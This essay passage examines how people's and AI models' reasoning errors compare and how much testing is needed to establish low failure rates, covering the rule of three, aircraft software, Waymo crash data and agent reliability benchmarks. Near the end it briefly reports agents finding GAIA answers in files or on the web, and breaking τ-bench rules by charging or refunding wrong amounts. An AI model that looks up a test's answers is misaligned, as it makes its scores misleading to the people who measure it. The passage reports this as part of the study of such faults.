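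So if we apply the distinction to people, we can't refuse on principle to apply it to machines, though the evidence in a particular case may favour one of them. The comparison must also use people's actual scores. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Anyone who assumed that people would score close to 100% on questions about soup and wagons would have made this mistake.

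### Can they correct themselves?

A common reply is that people see their mistake once someone points it out. Studdiford and Lupyan also say that a person who gets the painting question wrong can step back and recognise the error. Their retest did not measure this, because it repeated questions without telling people that their first answer was wrong. People often did not correct their mistakes when asked again, and some who left out triangles defended their choice when questioned.

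Models show a similar split. Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly always corrected its answer to the car wash question when Jo asked how the car would get washed. But *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), an essay on why models so often correct themselves mid-sentence, cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that models often can't reliably fix their reasoning without outside information. Asking them to revise without it can make their answers worse. The essay concludes that self-correction works when it rests on something concrete, such as a tool's output or a retrieved fact.

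More recent work suggests that models have some ability to find their own errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an internal signal that predicts which mistakes a model can correct, even though nothing in its outward behaviour does. This signal is separate from the probability the model assigns to its answer. A model needs a second source of information to detect a mistake, because whatever led it to choose an answer will also favour that answer.

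*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) had models write their reasoning as separate steps, look for the faulty one and start again from the last step that seemed correct. This worked better than revising unstructured reasoning, and larger models located errors more precisely. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as the main way to teach self-correction, and found that training on planted errors was not a substitute.

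People and models can therefore both accept a correction now, but they may still differ in whether they retain it. A person who has had the compass question explained may remember the explanation next week, while a model will be just as likely to make the same mistake in its next conversation unless someone retrains it or saves the correction where it can use it.

### A defence of pattern matching

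If people also reason by matching patterns, "pattern matching" is a much weaker criticism. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas go further and argue that pattern matching can do much of what critics say requires "real" intelligence. As evidence, they point out that language models can translate text even after its content words are replaced with nonsense, as with the football story described earlier.

One test used a Reddit post, only days old, asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw. After the replacement, OpenAI's o3 interpreted it as a question about whether the flavouring MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers put back one word, "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about whether Dutch smoked beef was safe to eat straight from the packet, with nearly all the other details of the story in place.

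On its own, a nonsense sentence such as "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything. But each sentence around it rules out some possibilities, even if it is nonsense too, and together they may leave very few. In one passage, a model translated this sentence as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas compare this to reading a blurred word with the help of the words around it.

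Studdiford and Lupyan think people can reason exactly, but largely with the help of inventions such as written numerals, diagrams and maps. For example, children learn the carrying procedure for addition at school, and most adults want paper for a long sum. They add that matching patterns suits everyday problems, where the details usually matter.

This defence has two weak points. First, people are much worse than models at decoding the nonsense passages, so the experiment is not direct evidence that the two work in the same way. Second, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas use "pattern" for anything from a single word to an abstract sentence template. If a pattern can be that abstract, a general rule might count as one, and it is hard to say what evidence could show that a system is *not* matching patterns. The soup study avoids this problem by testing a narrower claim, that irrelevant content changes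 the answer, and it found that this often happened with people.

### Failures that people do not share

Some critics argue that people make different kinds of mistakes from models. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that human errors occur at the edges of a person's knowledge, cluster by topic, get worse with tiredness and often come with an admission of ignorance. They say a language model is as likely to fail at calculus as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and sounds equally confident in both cases. They worry that a model that understands what makes a product profitable may still forget what money is.

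The soup study counts against part of this, because people got questions about stoves and wagons wrong and defended their answers, though neither subject is at the edge of anyone's knowledge. The models' errors weren't random either, since different models tended to fail on the same questions. Schneier and Sanders concede some similarities, such as that a question's phrasing affects the answers of both chatbots and people responding to opinion polls.

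In 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* that GPT-3's blunders showed it had no cognitive model of the world, and that its improvement over GPT-2 involved "zero qualitative change". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Alexander argued that young children use the same processes as adults less well, rather than lacking a special faculty for modelling the world. One child is very little evidence, and GPT-3 is long obsolete, but the exchange shows why a low score alone can't establish a difference in kind.

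The best evidence for such a difference comes from tasks that people find easy. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 could miscount a list when the right answer was 29, which is rarer in text than 30. No person would find 29 things harder to count than 30 for that reason. McCoy and colleagues warn that tests borrowed from human psychology may highlight strengths that models share with people and miss weaknesses that only models have. The soup study is a test of this type, so its results may make models and people look more alike than they are.

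Models also resembled people less as they improved. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best matched people's, was right only 61% of the time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 resembled people less because they avoided many common human mistakes, though DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning on questions that people found harder. Strong models can still make errors that most people avoid. GPT-5.2 scored 16 percentage points higher than people on the everyday questions, but it got the car wash question wrong every time Opper asked it, while most people in the poll got it right.

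## How much testing would show which kind of model one has?

Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only on the questions about soup and compass directions would not have learned that it always failed the car wash question. More testing might have helped, but whether testing finds such a failure depends on which cases the tester chooses as well as how many.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a tester draws n cases at random and the model gets them all right. If the model's error rate is e, the chance of this is (1 − e)ⁿ. By convention, the tester rejects any error rate that would give such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains is the solution of

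(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − e) ≈ −3. When e is small, ln(1 − e) is almost equal to −e, so

e ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no errors in n cases can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 cases without an error, and supporting a claim of below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one error occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 470 cases to support the 1% claim.

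The limit applies only to the distribution the cases came from. Both adders have an error rate of 0.9% on random sums, so each would get 300 in a row right about 7% of the time. A tester who saw this would correctly conclude that the error rate on random sums is below 1%. But the fragment adder would still be wrong 99% of the time in the shop.

Finding out which adder one has takes less work. Either adder gets about one in 111 random sums wrong. After a wrong answer, the tester can repeat the sum, because only the fragment adder is likely to give the same wrong answer again. This works even if the tester knows nothing about carrying.

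A tester who already suspects the weakness can start by asking the model for 2,555 + 1,445. A wrong answer favours the fragment adder by about 110 to 1, and a right answer rules it out.

### Why testing cannot establish very low error rates

Some systems must fail far less often than once in a thousand cases. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that critical equipment in civil aircraft cause fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

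Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight control program that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If it processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 per flight, so its error rate per input must be below about 3 in 10¹⁵. At that rate, even testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

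The problem is less severe for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 16 months. Butler and Finelli warn, however, that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

Fixing errors as they appear does not solve the problem either. In one program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement once 23 bugs had been removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

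Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining faults are increasingly hard to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

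To support a stronger claim, testers need to know something about how the system works. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that careful design and mathematical proof are evidence that a program has no faults, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate above zero.

Suppose an engineer who has studied a program thinks there is a 50% chance that it is perfect, and that it otherwise has an error rate of 1%. An imperfect program would pass 300 random tests only 5% of the time, so passing them all raises the probability that the program is perfect to about 95%. The engineer can then be about 95% sure that it will make no errors in the next million cases. With the rule of three alone, the same tests would allow for up to 10,000 errors.

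This reasoning depends heavily on the error rate the engineer assumes an imperfect program would have. If that rate is one in 10,000, the same tests raise the probability that the program is perfect only from 50% to 51%.

The engineer's analysis can also be mistaken. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) starts from the premise that the expensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents are "so often wrong". If an analysis puts a system's failure rate at one per billion hours, but there is a 1% chance that it is flawed and the true rate is one per 100,000 hours, the expected rate is about 100 times the one claimed.

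### What driverless miles show

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes a calculation of this kind by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers. Dividing three by this rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years to cover that distance.

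The taxi company Waymo has nearly reached that distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
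|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. Waymo had about 180 crashes with injuries, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. But Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. One death in the driverless cars' record would raise the distance required from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

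The lower injury rate is good evidence that the cars also cause fewer deaths, but this inference assumes that deaths and injuries have similar causes. A fault that caused no minor crashes before causing a fatal one would not show up in the injury rate.

Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. It had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of its injury crashes, and in some of them another driver presumably hit the Waymo.

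Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive and excludes motorways, but it can't yet adjust for the time of day. None of its five areas has much snow, so these figures are little evidence of how the cars would drive in snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Adding up miles also assumes that the system stays the same. In a December 2025 discussion in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quoted by Jones (2025), Strigini defended the RAND calculation but said that it depends on this assumption and on people using the system in the same way. Another contributor objected that every software update could invalidate earlier experience. Waymo pools the miles driven with all its software releases because splitting them up would leave too few for a useful comparison. It tests each new release separately before using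 it.

Some failures hardly affect crash rates. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stalled in the streets at the same time. Waymo's crash figures would include a crash in which someone hit a stalled car, but not the obstruction. Waymo also recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate, even though it may do the same at the next bus.

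The power cut also shows how a count of miles can overstate the amount of testing. A hundred cars running the same software will probably make much the same decision when they reach traffic lights that have gone dark, so together they provide little more evidence than one car, whereas a hundred human drivers would each decide separately. Waymo's cars can contact a person when they meet something unusual, but this works less well when many of them do it at once, as they may in a power cut.

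Waymo calculates its margins of error as if crashes were independent. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) show in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* how much this assumption can matter, using California records from 2017 to 2019 of how often test cars left self-driving mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month, with a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would, which raises the standard error to 1.6 points, so the improvement could easily have been chance. Crashes may cluster less than these events did, and Waymo's current advantage is far larger than the trend in those early records.

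### How to learn more from each test

A random sample of 300 sums contains only two or three long carries on average. A tester could instead draw 150 long carries and 150 other sums. If the system gets them all right, the rule of three limits its error rate to 2% in each group, and therefore to 2% for any mixture of the two. For random sums, this guarantee is weaker than the 1% from a random sample of 300, but it also holds in the shop if the error rate within each group stays the same.

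If the system does make errors, the tester can weight each group's error rate by how common the group is. For example, a system that fails on 20% of long carries and on nothing else has an error rate of 0.18% on random sums and about 20% in the shop.

For AI agents, Pan and colleagues recommend a similar approach that they call accelerated testing. Testers introduce misleading content, corrupted memory and broken tools instead of waiting for them to occur. To turn the results into a failure rate, they still need to know how often these conditions arise in use.

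Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a collection of human crashes contains situations that people handle badly, so it is unlikely to include one that people handle easily and the software does not, such as a junction where the traffic lights have lost power.

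Testers can choose only the kinds of cases they have thought of. Nobody knew to test KataGo on ring positions until a program trained to attack it found them. An automated search can find weaknesses that people would miss, but if it finds none, it may just have been too weak.

Perturbation tests, which change a case and compare the answers, often work without an answer key. If a model gives different answers to two wordings of the same problem, at least one must be wrong. Adding one to either number in a sum must raise the answer by one, so a tester who doesn't know the correct sum can still tell that the fragment adder has made a mistake when its answer drops from 3,999 to 3,000. But these tests miss an error if the model fails both versions in the same way, as the fragment adder does when the tester only swaps the two numbers.

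**Estimating failures too rare to have appeared.** Language models generate text according to word probabilities. A tester with access to those probabilities can calculate the chance that a prompt will produce a particular harmful answer, even if the model has never given it. The tester can then use the prompts with the highest chances to estimate the highest chance in a much larger set of prompts.

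Suppose a tester tries 1,000 prompts. The chance of the harmful answer is above one in a million for ten of them, and above one in 100,000 for only one, so prompts with ten times the risk are a tenth as common. If this pattern continues, about one in 100 million prompts will nearly always produce the harmful answer. But running each of the 1,000 prompts once would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer.

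Flood engineers use a similar method to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. The estimate is reliable only if the pattern continues, and the tester must specify the harmful answer in advance. The method also fails when there are no near misses to extrapolate from. The fragment adder's chance of error is zero on most sums and one on the rest, so a sample without long carries would contain no sign of the problem.

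**Inspecting the mechanism.** Someone who knows how the fragment adder works can predict its failures and then confirm the prediction with a few sums. Researchers have come close to this kind of knowledge for the network that adds by rotation, but there are only 12,769 possible sums, so they could also have tested every one. Inspection would be most valuable for large models in domains too big to test fully, but those models are also much harder to inspect.

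Finding the right mechanism in a system does not show that the system always uses it. The random-walk taxi network had an accurate map of the streets but sometimes failed to track its position. Testers can still use inspection to find where failures are most likely and concentrate their tests there.

### Are AI agents becoming more reliable?

Repeated runs distinguish systematic failures from sporadic ones, but most benchmarks run each task only once. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from early 2024 to mid-2026. The 165 GAIA tasks involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning, while the τ-bench tasks simulate customer service for an airline.

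They used twelve measures in four groups:

- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
- **Robustness:** how well the agent copes with broken tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two.
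- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are.

The outcome measure is the average across tasks of (2p − 1)², described earlier, where p is the success rate on a task. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 if all or none of the runs succeed, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. Of two agents that both succeed 60% of the time, one that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that succeeds in three of the five runs on every task scores 0.04.

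Agents look somewhat more consistent than they are when each task is run only five times. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run should score 0, but over five runs it will average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure and sometimes split four to one or five to zero. After correcting for this, a score of 0.85 means that two new runs of the same task would have different outcomes about 9% of the time.

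The next table gives the range of scores among the 15 agents from Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The lowest and highest scores in each row can belong to different agents.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Copes with broken tools | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Copes with reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
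| Confidence separates successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Overall reliability, leaving out safety | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy has risen steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, so their runs vary more.

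The agents' performance generally suffered less from broken tools than from reworded instructions. Newer models estimated their overall success rate more accurately than older ones, but on GAIA they were no better at predicting which tasks they would fail. The most accurate of the 15 agents scored only 0.54 on this, so its confidence would be almost useless for deciding which answers a person should check.

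Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The overall score leaves out safety so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster.

How far reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale used to measure them. Many agents already had nearly perfect scores for coping with broken tools, so that measure could hardly improve. The agent with the lowest overall reliability was 0.31 short of a perfect reliability score, and the agent with the highest was 0.13 short, a 58% smaller shortfall. Their shortfalls from perfect accuracy were 83% and 25%, a reduction of 70%. On this comparison, which ignores release dates, reliability lags only slightly behind accuracy.

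An agent can score high on consistency by repeatedly failing the same tasks, which is largely why the least accurate agent scored 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues point out that only perfect accuracy guarantees reliability, in reply to the objection that good enough models will be reliable anyway.

The tests also had faults. An earlier version of the consistency formula gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all agree, so the figures in the first version of the paper are out of date. Some agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or on the web until the team blocked access. In τ-bench, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the team used only the other 26. The safety scores depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-4o, which can make mistakes.

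*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026), a separate test of assistants for car drivers, also found inconsistent results. In some tasks, the assistant had to resolve an ambiguous request by asking the driver or looking up information. Even the leading reasoning models tested consistently passed fewer than half of these tasks, because they often acted too soon.

Such small benchmarks also show little about rare failures. By the rule of three, an agent that completed all 26 airline tasks without a serious violation could still commit one on up to about 11% of similar tasks. Running each task five times does not lower that limit, because the extra runs add no new tasks.
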